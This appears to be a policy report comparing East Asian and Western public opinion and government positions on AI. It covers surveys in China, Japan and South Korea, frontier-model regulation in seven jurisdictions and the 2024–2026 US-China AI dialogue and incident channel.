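Surveys in China find great enthusiasm for AI. Trust in AI rose by nine percentage points between November 2023 and October 2025, according to Telum Media. S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports that 89% of online adults in China had used AI tools in the past year, and about half of these users did so both at work and in their personal lives.

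Many of the same people worry about their jobs. In S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), about half of online adults in China agreed that AI might replace their jobs, roughly the same share as in the United States. Fear of unemployment therefore does not explain why Americans view AI much less favourably.

Trust in institutions probably explains part of the difference in attitudes toward AI. China leads the United States by 33 points on Edelman's general trust index and by 55 points on trust in AI. If people extend their trust in companies and officials to the technology, that could account for more than half of the gap on AI. The comparison is crude because the index averages trust in four institutions and comes from a different survey. The explanation also fails for South Korea, where general trust is about the same as in the United States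 but the share of people mainly concerned about AI is a third as large.

### South Korea: heavy use and fear for jobs

S&P Global found that 79% of online adults in South Korea used AI tools in 2026, almost twice the share in 2024. About two-thirds thought AI might replace their own jobs.

Pew's 2026 results, reported in part by the Russian news site APN (2026), show the same mixture. In South Korea, 76% of people expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, tied with Australia for the highest share among the 37 countries, compared with 71% in the United States, 61% in Britain and 60% in France. South Koreans are also the most likely to think AI will widen the gap between rich and poor (54%, against 46% of Americans). Yet South Korea is one of the few countries where more people are mainly excited than mainly concerned about AI in daily life. The excited share was 21%, almost unchanged from the year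 before.

These answers are consistent. Someone can enjoy a chatbot that saves an hour a day and still expect it to put a colleague out of work. Pew's main question is about daily life, where South Koreans see the benefits, while its question on jobs is about the whole economy.

The 74% in the Ipsos survey and the 21% or 22% in Pew's surveys are also compatible. Ipsos counts everyone who feels excited, including people who also feel nervous. In Pew's 2025 survey, 22% of South Koreans were mainly excited and another 61% were equally excited and concerned, so 83% felt at least as much excitement as concern. The combined share was 71% in Japan, 70% in Germany and 48% in the United States.

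In South Korea, 52% of people under 35 told Pew in 2025 that they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with only 6% of those aged 50 or over. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot, 39% were mainly excited about AI, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

### Japan: closer to Germany than to China

In Pew's 2025 survey, Japanese and German answers to the main question differed by no more than two percentage points, so Japan's low excitement about AI stands out only in comparison with China and South Korea. In Japan, 53% of people had heard a lot about AI, the highest share in any of the 25 countries surveyed, so a lack of awareness doesn't explain the low excitement.

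Concern about AI in Japan used to depend mainly on age. In 2025, 38% of people aged 50 or over were mainly concerned, compared with 14% of those under 35. That is starting to change because, according to APN, the recent rise in concern in several countries comes from young people, and Japan is among the clearest examples.

Other evidence suggests that Japanese people are getting used to AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes Japan as a case study in "AI trust takeoff" because trust in AI brands is rising fast there. But people may come to trust Google's or OpenAI's products while growing more worried about AI's effects on society.

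Japanese and South Korean respondents are also unusually comfortable with machines that act in the physical world. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed a 2024 survey of 29 countries by the International Social Survey Programme. On average, 57% of people would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more at ease with both. This is encouraging for the Japanese government, which hopes robots and self-driving vehicles will make up for a shortage of workers.

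Pew's and Edelman's surveys do not include Taiwan, so they cannot be used to compare its public with others in East Asia. Taiwan's 2024 online assembly dealt with deepfake advertisements rather than AI in general.

### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

Pew also asked how much people trust various governments and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. South Koreans trusted the United States (58%) about as much as their own country (55%) and the EU (53%). Trust was lower in Japan, at 41% for the United States, 41% for Japan itself and 43% for the EU. More than a third of Japanese respondents were not sure about the EU, and a fifth were not sure about their own country.

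Only 21% of people in South Korea and 7% in Japan trusted China to regulate AI. Japan's share was the lowest of the 25 countries surveyed, below even that of the United States (13%). A Japanese government would have a hard time persuading voters to accept rules written in Beijing. But Pew found that these answers closely follow people's general opinion of a country, so they probably reflect views of China more than views of its AI rules. The interviews also took place a year before Washington briefly restricted exports of American models, which may have changed how its allies feel.

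People who are excited about AI trust their government more to regulate it. In South Korea, 66% of those who were mainly excited trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 40% of those who were mainly concerned. In Japan, the figures were 52% and 32%. The survey by Poushter and colleagues cannot establish which attitude leads to the other. Trust in regulators may make people less afraid of AI, or liking the technology may make them less demanding of regulators.

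### Do people fear a catastrophe?

None of these questions measures fear of an AI catastrophe. A respondent in Shanghai who says AI products excite her is probably thinking of the chatbot on her phone, and she might still want to ban superintelligence.

GZERO Media (2026) reports that the British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, of which Japan was the only one in East Asia. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. That figure is an average for all 15 countries, and respondents who chose AI development could have been worried about unemployment, fake videos or human extinction. Morning Consult found that people worried most about misinformation, job losses and data privacy, and that fewer were concerned about threats to human civilisation.

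The most direct evidence from China is more than three years old. In April 2023 Zeng Yi and his colleagues asked 566 people across China about that spring's open letter on pausing AI training. Just over a quarter supported a pause of at least six months on models more powerful than GPT-4. About nine in ten wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model that serves the public. The sample was small, and few people in China had used a large model at the time. Still, the survey shows that a large majority can support safety rules while only a minority supports a pause.

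The warnings of Chinese scientists don't show what the public thinks, because those who speak out about extinction are a small and unusual group. To learn whether people in Seoul or Shenzhen would accept a slowdown in AI, pollsters would have to ask them about one and mention its downsides, such as later medical advances or slower economic growth. The answers might also depend on whether other countries would slow down too.

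### Why the answers are hard to compare

Pew and Gallup each published a poll of 37 countries in September 2026, with opposite headlines. On September 17, Pew reported concern about AI and gloomy expectations about jobs. On September 22, Gallup reported that optimism outweighed concern (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). More people felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Differences in the questions could explain most of the contrast between the polls. Many people who feel positive about AI on balance also expect it to destroy jobs, as the South Korean results show.

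Online panels exclude people who don't use the internet, roughly a fifth of China's population, and tend to attract people who like technology. If 89% of China's online adults use AI and no offline adults do, the share of all adults is closer to 70%. For a survey that Google commissioned in autumn 2025, Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of Japan and South Korea. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three points. Leaving out villagers and the elderly could cause a much larger error, which interviewing 10,000 people online would not reduce.

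People in different countries may use a survey scale differently. Suppose people in two countries hold exactly the same views about AI and answer on a five-point scale like Edelman's, but in one country two in five people with a mild opinion prefer to tick the middle.

| Answer | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly embrace | 10% | 10% |
| Somewhat embrace | 35% | 21% |
| Neither | 20% | 44% |
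| Somewhat reject | 25% | 15% |
| Strongly reject | 10% | 10% |

The pollster adds up the top two answers and reports that 45% of people in country A embrace AI, but only 31% in country B. The 14-point gap comes entirely from how people fill in the form, because the share who reject AI (the bottom two answers) is also lower in country B, at 25% against 35%. If people in country B were more hostile to AI, fewer would embrace it and more would reject it, as in Australia, where few people are excited and many are nervous.

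In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which uses Ipsos data, Japanese respondents have some of the lowest rates of agreement with every statement about AI, whether favourable or not. Their low agreement with favourable statements therefore seems partly to reflect a reluctance to agree with any statement, and the Ipsos figures probably exaggerate how unenthusiastic Japan is. Pew's question is less open to this problem, because its middle answer expresses a definite mixed feeling, and almost as many Germans as Japanese chose it. A habit of choosing the middle answer also couldn't explain the contrast between China and the United States, where the balance of opinion is reversed.

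Some people in China may hide their doubts about AI from a pollster. Researchers can estimate how many with a list experiment. They show half of the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I do not trust the government to control AI". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit to agreeing with the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who do. Until someone does this for AI, it is safer to treat China's 87% as an upper limit. Some Chinese results are also hard for outsiders to check. Stanford HAI notes that the 2025 figures it received from Ipsos for China may not appear in the company's own reports.

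Translation can change the meaning of a survey question. The English word "concern" can mean worry or interest, but its usual dictionary equivalent in Japanese, *kanshin*, mostly means interest, so a careless translation could turn a question about worry into one about interest. A Chinese question about AI *anquan* might make one person think of runaway machines and another of stolen passwords. Even familiar political terms need changing. Pew Research Center asks people in most countries to place themselves between left and right, but in Japan and South Korea it uses a scale from "extremely progressive" to "extremely conservative". Gallup designed AI questions for more than 140 countries, and Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is easy to understand in one country may confuse people in another where few have come across AI.

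National averages also hide a lot of disagreement within countries. Bautista and colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI. National averages can still differ widely. If 62.5% of people in one country and 37.5% in another, equally large one were worried about AI, that 25-point gap would account for only about 6% of the variation, because most of it would come from disagreement within each country. But even with a gap that large, nationality would be a weak predictor of any one person's view.

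### Does public opinion change policy?

Public anger over deepfakes has changed the law, most clearly in South Korea. In August 2024 South Koreans learned that people were sharing sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls, students and teachers on the messaging app Telegram. Protests followed, and about a month later the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch such material, punishable by up to three years in prison. Taiwan's anti-fraud law, passed after the citizens' assembly, may be another example.

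The link is less clear in China and Japan. When the face-swapping app Zao became hugely popular in China in 2019, users objected to its privacy terms and the industry ministry summoned its owner within days. Rules in force from January 2020 required companies to label deepfake audio and video and banned the use of deepfakes for fake news, and fuller rules followed in 2023. The outcry may have helped bring about these rules, but the government had its own reasons to control fake videos. In Japan, voice actors began a campaign against unauthorised AI copies in 2024, and the government is now considering whether it needs a law to protect people's voices. The Cabinet Office gave public concern as one reason for the AI Promotion Act, but the Act contains no penalties.

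Fear of losing jobs has had much less effect. It is strongest in South Korea, yet President Lee won the 2025 election there after promising heavy investment in AI, and his government now plans to give everyone a free chatbot. Japan's government sees a shortage of workers as a bigger problem than a shortage of jobs. China's leaders have reason to fear youth unemployment, but this has not visibly slowed the AI Plus initiative. All three governments offer training or help with using AI, which may make adapting easier but does not slow automation.

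Governments give up less by banning sexual deepfakes than by slowing automation. A sexual deepfake has a victim and a culprit, and banning it costs the AI industry almost nothing. Slowing automation would mean giving up some of the growth that these governments want from AI while their populations shrink. Measures against catastrophic risk could also reduce that growth, and governments would have to adopt them before there were any victims to stir public support.

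## How do East Asian and Western positions differ, and what explains it?

Positions on frontier AI vary within both the West and East Asia. The EU and South Korea have written safety duties for it into law, while the United States, Britain, Japan and Taiwan rely mostly on voluntary measures. China differs from all of them mainly in controlling what chatbots tell the public. Political systems, the technology race and shrinking populations each explain part of this pattern. Cultural tradition explains little about what governments do, though it may affect how people feel about machines.

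### Three Western positions

The American government wants its companies to stay ahead in AI. Its page on *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. In June 2026 the administration became more cautious. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that, under a new order, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release.

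The caution did not lead to regulation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents Trump's "superintelligence" order of September 29 as the start of a new era. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the administration unveiled an accord with the industry on the same day, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Some states are stricter. California, for example, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

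The EU has the strictest law of the three. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

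Britain has no such law, but its leaders talk about losing control of AI more than most leaders do. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Britain would pass its own legislation later, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

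The British government has reason to worry because its own testers, at the AI Security Institute, see "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### Seven governments compared

The table shows official positions in December 2026. It leaves out what experts and the public think.

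| | Binding duties for frontier models | Open weights | Loss of control in official texts | Preferred forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | None on dangerous abilities; chatbots must pass content tests | Encourages them, but has proposed export controls | Prominent since 2025, mostly in speeches and voluntary guidelines | United Nations and WAICO |
| Japan | None | No special limits | Absent from both basic plans | G7 |
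| South Korea | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations; most fines suspended | No special limits | Described in non-binding principles | AI summits and APEC |
| Taiwan | None on companies | No special limits, but the public sector may not use DeepSeek | Listed in the risk framework for ministries | Bilateral ties and APEC |
| United States | None in federal law; some in state law | Encourages American ones | Minor; the 2025 plan supports research on controlling AI | Bilateral deals |
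| EU | Yes, above 10²⁵ operations | Less paperwork, except for models with systemic risk | One of the main risks in the code of practice for developers | Its own law as a model, the G7 and the UN |
| United Kingdom | None | No special limits; the government tests them | Central to the prime minister's proposals | G20 |

None of the seven governments bans developers from publishing a model's weights just because the model is very capable. Their statements about open models differ more than their policies do.

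### Which differences are real?

Only China makes a chatbot's launch depend on its political content. A Chinese company may not offer the public a chatbot that mocks Xi, for example. Western governments also have opinions about what models should say. In July 2025, Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that were ideologically neutral. But that order covers only government purchases, and American companies may still offer the public a chatbot that mocks the president.

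East Asian governments also emphasize adoption more than Western ones do, although all seven governments want people to use AI. China and Japan measure their progress largely by how widely people and companies use it, and South Korea is about to offer everyone a free chatbot. American officials talk more about having the best models.

Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, describes a meeting in Tokyo where an expert from a leading Chinese university drew the same contrast and said that AGI was not driving Party policy. One unnamed academic's remarks to foreigners who want less rivalry are weak evidence of what China's leaders think, but they are consistent with the AI Plus policy.

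China also treats AI development as a right of poorer countries. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". The American government sees its technology more as something to sell to friends and keep from rivals. American officials can therefore defend limits on chip exports as a security measure, while Chinese diplomats attack them as unfair to developing countries. The Chinese argument is self-serving, since China is the main target of the chip controls and wants other countries to adopt its models, but African governments with no AI industry may still agree with it.

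### Which differences shrink on inspection?

Xi wants AI to remain "always under human control", and Burnham similarly wants humans to "always retain control" of it. They probably agree that a machine should not be in charge, but they would disagree about which people should be, because in China that role belongs to the Party.

China regulates how companies use personal data, though many Westerners assume it cares little about privacy. Its regulators had banned more than 100 apps for misusing personal data by 2020, and it passed a general law on personal information in 2021. The United States relies mostly on state laws and rules for particular industries. China's rules restrain companies far more than they restrain the police, so the remaining difference is in the state's power rather than in whether Chinese people value privacy.

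South Korea's duties for frontier developers closely resemble the EU's, while Britain has none, so the contrast between a strict Europe and a relaxed East Asia is also misleading. South Korea and the EU differ much more in their penalties. The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue up to $300 million, while South Korea could fine it at most about $20,000.

### Political system

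Political systems help explain policy on AI and political censorship, where the six democratic governments resemble one another and China stands apart. Courts and opposition parties make it hard for an elected government to ban a chatbot over what it says about the government.

On frontier safety, China's voluntary framework has more in common with Japan's guidelines than with the EU's law. The difference between Japan and South Korea is the hardest to explain by wealth, political system or alliances. Both are rich democracies allied with the United States, but only South Korea imposes binding duties on frontier developers.

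Legal habits may explain that better than democracy does. South Korea has long passed framework laws for new technology, including a broad one on "intelligent informatization" in 2020, whereas Japanese ministries prefer guidelines. They drafted principles for AI research in 2017, and in 2021 the economy ministry said binding rules for all AI systems were unnecessary for the time being.

Elections can also change policy even when the political system stays the same. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

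### Position in the technology race

A country that leads in AI has reason to avoid rules that might make it lose that lead, while a country that is behind has reason to spread its technology cheaply, build its own models and avoid burdening its developers. These incentives fit the United States and China well. They also best explain why China encourages open weights, since a company with fewer chips can give its models away to win users it could not easily serve from its own data centres.

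The EU does not fit the pattern, because it has the strictest law even though its best-known developer, the French company Mistral, is well behind the leaders. One possible explanation is that strict rules do little harm to a country if they apply mainly to foreign developers. South Korea's law is consistent with this, since probably no existing Korean model reaches its threshold. But the explanation does not fit Japan, which has no frontier developer to protect and still imposes no duties on foreign ones.

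Being close to the frontier can also make a government more cautious. The United States began asking to see models before release only after its own companies had built models that were exceptionally good at hacking. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group explained China's new tone on safety similarly. A country's position in the race may therefore affect which risks its government notices, as well as what it wants.

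### Economic and demographic need

Ageing populations and labour shortages should lead governments to favour rapid adoption and light rules. Japan fits this prediction almost perfectly. China and Taiwan fit it fairly well, and all three put much of their hope in robots and factories.

Countries with ageing populations do not always regulate AI lightly. South Korean women have fewer than one child each on average, one of the lowest rates in the world, yet South Korea is the only one of the four with binding rules for frontier models. Germany and Italy are ageing too, and both supported the EU's AI Act. The United States has a younger population than any of these countries but resists regulation.

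As in Japan, need explains the enthusiasm for using AI better than it explains the rules, because testing whether a laboratory's model helps people build weapons would not stop nursing homes from using robots.

### Confucian, Buddhist and Shinto ideas

Another common explanation is that East Asian traditions make people more comfortable with machines. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the religious version of this explanation. Shinto, Japan's native religion, teaches that divine spirits live in mountains, seas and flowers, and over 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices. Some Buddhists believe that even rivers and mountains can attain enlightenment. People raised with such ideas may find it natural to treat a robot as part of the living world.

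Medieval Christians, by contrast, ranked everything from rocks up through plants, animals and humans to angels and God. Yam and colleagues argue that Westerners kept the belief in human superiority even as many lost their faith. A clever machine then looks like an outsider that threatens people's jobs and their sense of being special.

Confucian thinkers understand people largely through their roles in relationships, such as parent and child or ruler and subject. From this, a philosopher can infer that a machine deserves a place in society if it performs its role well, whether or not it has a mind. But most Confucian roles are unequal, so the same tradition could justify strict human authority over machines.

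The other traditions are just as flexible. Japanese folklore includes *tsukumogami*, old tools that come to life and sometimes take revenge on owners who threw them away, so someone who believes that objects have spirits may fear them. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) points out that writers on AI ethics often invoke culture but rarely develop a theory of it, and that culture keeps changing.

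Culture doesn't explain policy well. If it did, the four East Asian governments would take similar positions and worry less than Western ones about losing control, but their positions differ, and China's leaders talk about control constantly. Culture also changes too slowly to explain why Japan rewrote its plan after six months or why American policy shifted in June 2026. It could still influence what people want from AI, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

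### What Ge and colleagues found

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, compared European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people. They drew on a theory from cultural psychology that people with an "independent" view of the self see themselves as separate from their surroundings and try to change them, while people with an "interdependent" view see themselves as part of their surroundings and adjust to them. They expected the independent view to be more common among European Americans, the interdependent view to be more common among Chinese people, and African Americans to show a mixture of the two.

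A pilot study tested this assumption with 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese participants. Each chose one of seven pictures of a person and an environment, with arrows showing how strongly each influenced the other. On a scale where 7 meant the person had much more influence, the averages were 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese participants.

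For the main study, the researchers analysed answers from 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each participant read about one imaginary AI system that managed a home, looked after people's well-being, helped a team, taught students, protected wildlife or detected errors in a factory. They then rated how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected with it. They also chose one description from each of nine pairs, such as an AI with feelings or one without.

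| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connecting with AI (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer AI that interacts on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The three groups differed least on control, the question most relevant to AI safety. Differences between the groups accounted for 33% of the variation in how much influence people wanted AI to have, 17% for connection and only 5% for control. Chinese participants still considered control important. They might, for example, want an AI tutor that takes some initiative but that they can switch off.

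The samples were small and differed in other ways. The Chinese participants were about nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and 70% were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. The results held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI. A third of the Chinese recruits failed the checks for careless answers, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans, but including those who failed did not change the results.

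A more basic weakness is that the pilot and the main study had different participants, so Ge and colleagues could not check whether the people with an interdependent view of the self were also the ones who wanted a more autonomous AI. The groups differed in both respects, which fits the theory but does not show that one difference caused the other. Better experiences with technology could also explain the Chinese participants' preferences. The study included no Japanese, Korean or Taiwanese participants, and nobody read about a system that could escape human control.

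### Do other experiments agree?

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with the same questions, but researchers have tested related ideas. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 600 people in Japan and 604 Americans from an earlier study played games for small amounts of money.

In one game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could share, giving both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. In the United States, 75% of second players shared with a human but only 34% shared with an AI. In Japan, the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Japanese players who had cheated an AI also felt guiltier than Americans who had, at 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

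Choices people make with real money at stake are better evidence than their answers about imaginary machines. But a person who feels bad about cheating a machine might still want the government to test it. The Japanese results also date from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

Psychologists in Canada surveyed 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States about chatbots. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than talking to a stranger, while Americans strongly preferred the stranger. Japanese participants rated talking to a chatbot, relative to talking to a human, more favourably than Americans did, but they were no more accepting of someone else's friendship with a chatbot.

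The same survey does not fit the Shinto explanation well. Shinto is a Japanese religion, but Chinese participants were more likely than Japanese ones to attribute spirits or minds to objects. In an earlier part of the research, students in Canada of East Asian and European descent did not differ in animism, the belief that natural things and objects have spirits. The East Asian students were still more inclined to see robots as conscious and more positive about chatbots, though those born in Canada were less keen than those born elsewhere. This suggests that attitudes depend partly on where people grow up.

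Findings on attitudes to robots are even more mixed. Yam and colleagues acknowledge that some studies have found that East Asians like robots more than Westerners do, while others have found the opposite. Karpus and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and South Korea had more experience of robots but viewed them less positively than Americans, Australians and French people did. People who have seen robots struggle with simple tasks may expect less of them.

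South Korea also does not fit the religious explanation. More than a quarter of its people were Christians in the 2015 census, compared with about 1% in Japan, yet South Koreans are more excited about AI than Japanese people are. Overall, the experiments suggest that people in China, and sometimes in Japan, relate to machines differently from Americans. They do not show that East Asians share a common attitude or that anyone there wants weaker safeguards.

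### How much of the disagreement is misunderstanding?

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and colleagues in Britain and China argued in 2020 that people overestimate how much clashing values prevent cooperation on AI and underestimate the harm done by misunderstanding. Gabbott notes in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that their paper received little attention outside academia, although they described a global agreement on AI as achievable.

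One example of misunderstanding comes from the translation of China's 2017 AI plan, which set the goal of becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions turned this into "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, then told an audience that China planned to dominate the industry by that date. Another example is China's social credit system, which was a collection of separate schemes, many aimed at fraud or unpaid debts. Many Westerners imagine it as one score for every citizen.

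ÓhÉigeartaigh and his colleagues also argued that governments can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. A Chinese official may fear a runaway model as a threat to the Party, and a European official as a threat to human rights, but both could accept the same incident reporting form. Critics reply that such agreements may be too vague to mean much, or may collapse when circumstances change. That danger is serious for a phrase like "human control", but less so for a rule that specifies what to report, to whom and within how many hours.

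More recent research gives values a larger role. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), many participants said that AI ethics frameworks fail in other countries because they assume particular ideas of harm, fairness and appropriate behaviour. That is a good reason not to expect one worldwide rule on what a chatbot may say about religion or the family. Differences in values matter much less for biological weapons, because no government wants an AI model to help criminals build them.

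Misunderstanding is the weakest explanation for disputes in which governments already understand each other, such as the one over advanced chips. American officials know why China wants the chips, and Chinese officials know why the United States withholds them, so better translation would not settle the dispute.

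## What have the talks between China and the United States achieved?

The talks have produced a joint statement on nuclear weapons, an official dialogue on AI and a promise to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but China's government left this out of its own account. None of the agreements limits what either country may build, and neither government has explained publicly how the incident channel would work.

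### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks six months earlier. The meeting lasted one day and ended without a joint statement or a date for another.

The meeting disappointed people mainly because the delegations wanted to discuss different things. The Americans came to talk about the risks of advanced systems and complained about China's misuse of AI. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side, which protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Export controls on chips were the most important of these restrictions, and American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over them.

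In November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva meeting with leading to this agreement. It was China's first such commitment; the United States, Britain and France had made theirs in 2022.

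Both sides gave up little by making the statement, since neither is known to want a machine that can launch missiles by itself. It also covers only the final decision to launch. If AI software wrongly reported an incoming attack, a president might have a few minutes to respond and no way to check the report. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on red lines and detailed rules for assessing the risks, and to bring in Russia, Britain and France.

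Biden left office two months after the summit in Peru, and the Trump administration spent much of 2025 in a trade war with China. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that the two countries would set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it did not say what the dialogue would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has spoken most often for the American side, called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", which include terrorists and criminal gangs. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader agenda that included a "race to the top" on safety.

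Bessent's goal would be hard for China to meet. Anyone, including terrorists, can download China's open-weight models, so if China took the goal literally, it would have to stop publishing the most capable ones.

Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months. American and Chinese officials discussed AI on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September, as part of wider trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". In diplomatic language, "candid" usually means that the two sides disagreed. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue, which means 28 months had passed since Geneva.

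Handling AI through the trade talks has advantages because Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, have direct access to their presidents and already meet regularly. But trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, so they may be tempted to demand something in return for agreeing to a safety measure. They also have little experience testing AI models.

### Washington, September 2026

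American officials announced the plan for an incident line before the presidents met, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). After Xi's state visit ended on September 25, each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the AI passages in both lists.

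| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Contacts and deadlines | None | None |

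The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese passage uses only "AI". When the presidents met again in November, Xinhua used "super intelligence" in its summary of Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" in its summary of Xi's.

The two names could cause trouble, depending on how Trump's science adviser defines superintelligence. If American lawyers decide it means only the most advanced systems, an accident with an ordinary model would fall under the Chinese version of the agreement but not the American one. If they treat the word as another name for AI, the two versions will match.

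Neither passage mentions testing, CBRN misuse, loss of control or chips. Xi came closest to raising chips in his talks with Trump on September 24. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he said the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI and for humans to keep control of it. Trump replied that AI mattered to humanity's future and that the two countries should keep talking about it. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

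China's foreign ministry announced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, separate from the AI channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports both, and notes that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. The memorandum could matter a great deal in an AI emergency, because officers might be the first to mistake a malfunction for an attack.

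### Did the November exchange take place?

Public accounts do not make clear whether officials held a separate AI session in November. On October 8 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, advised him to ask "the competent department", which she did not name, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that as of November 17 the two governments still had not announced a date.

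The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, during the APEC summit, may have served as the exchange. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release and to set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). However, five days after the summit ended, Abiri (2026) still described the exchange as due that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese business magazine Caixin.

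The two sides described the results of the Shenzhen meeting differently. In Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The article reports no agreement on military AI and does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

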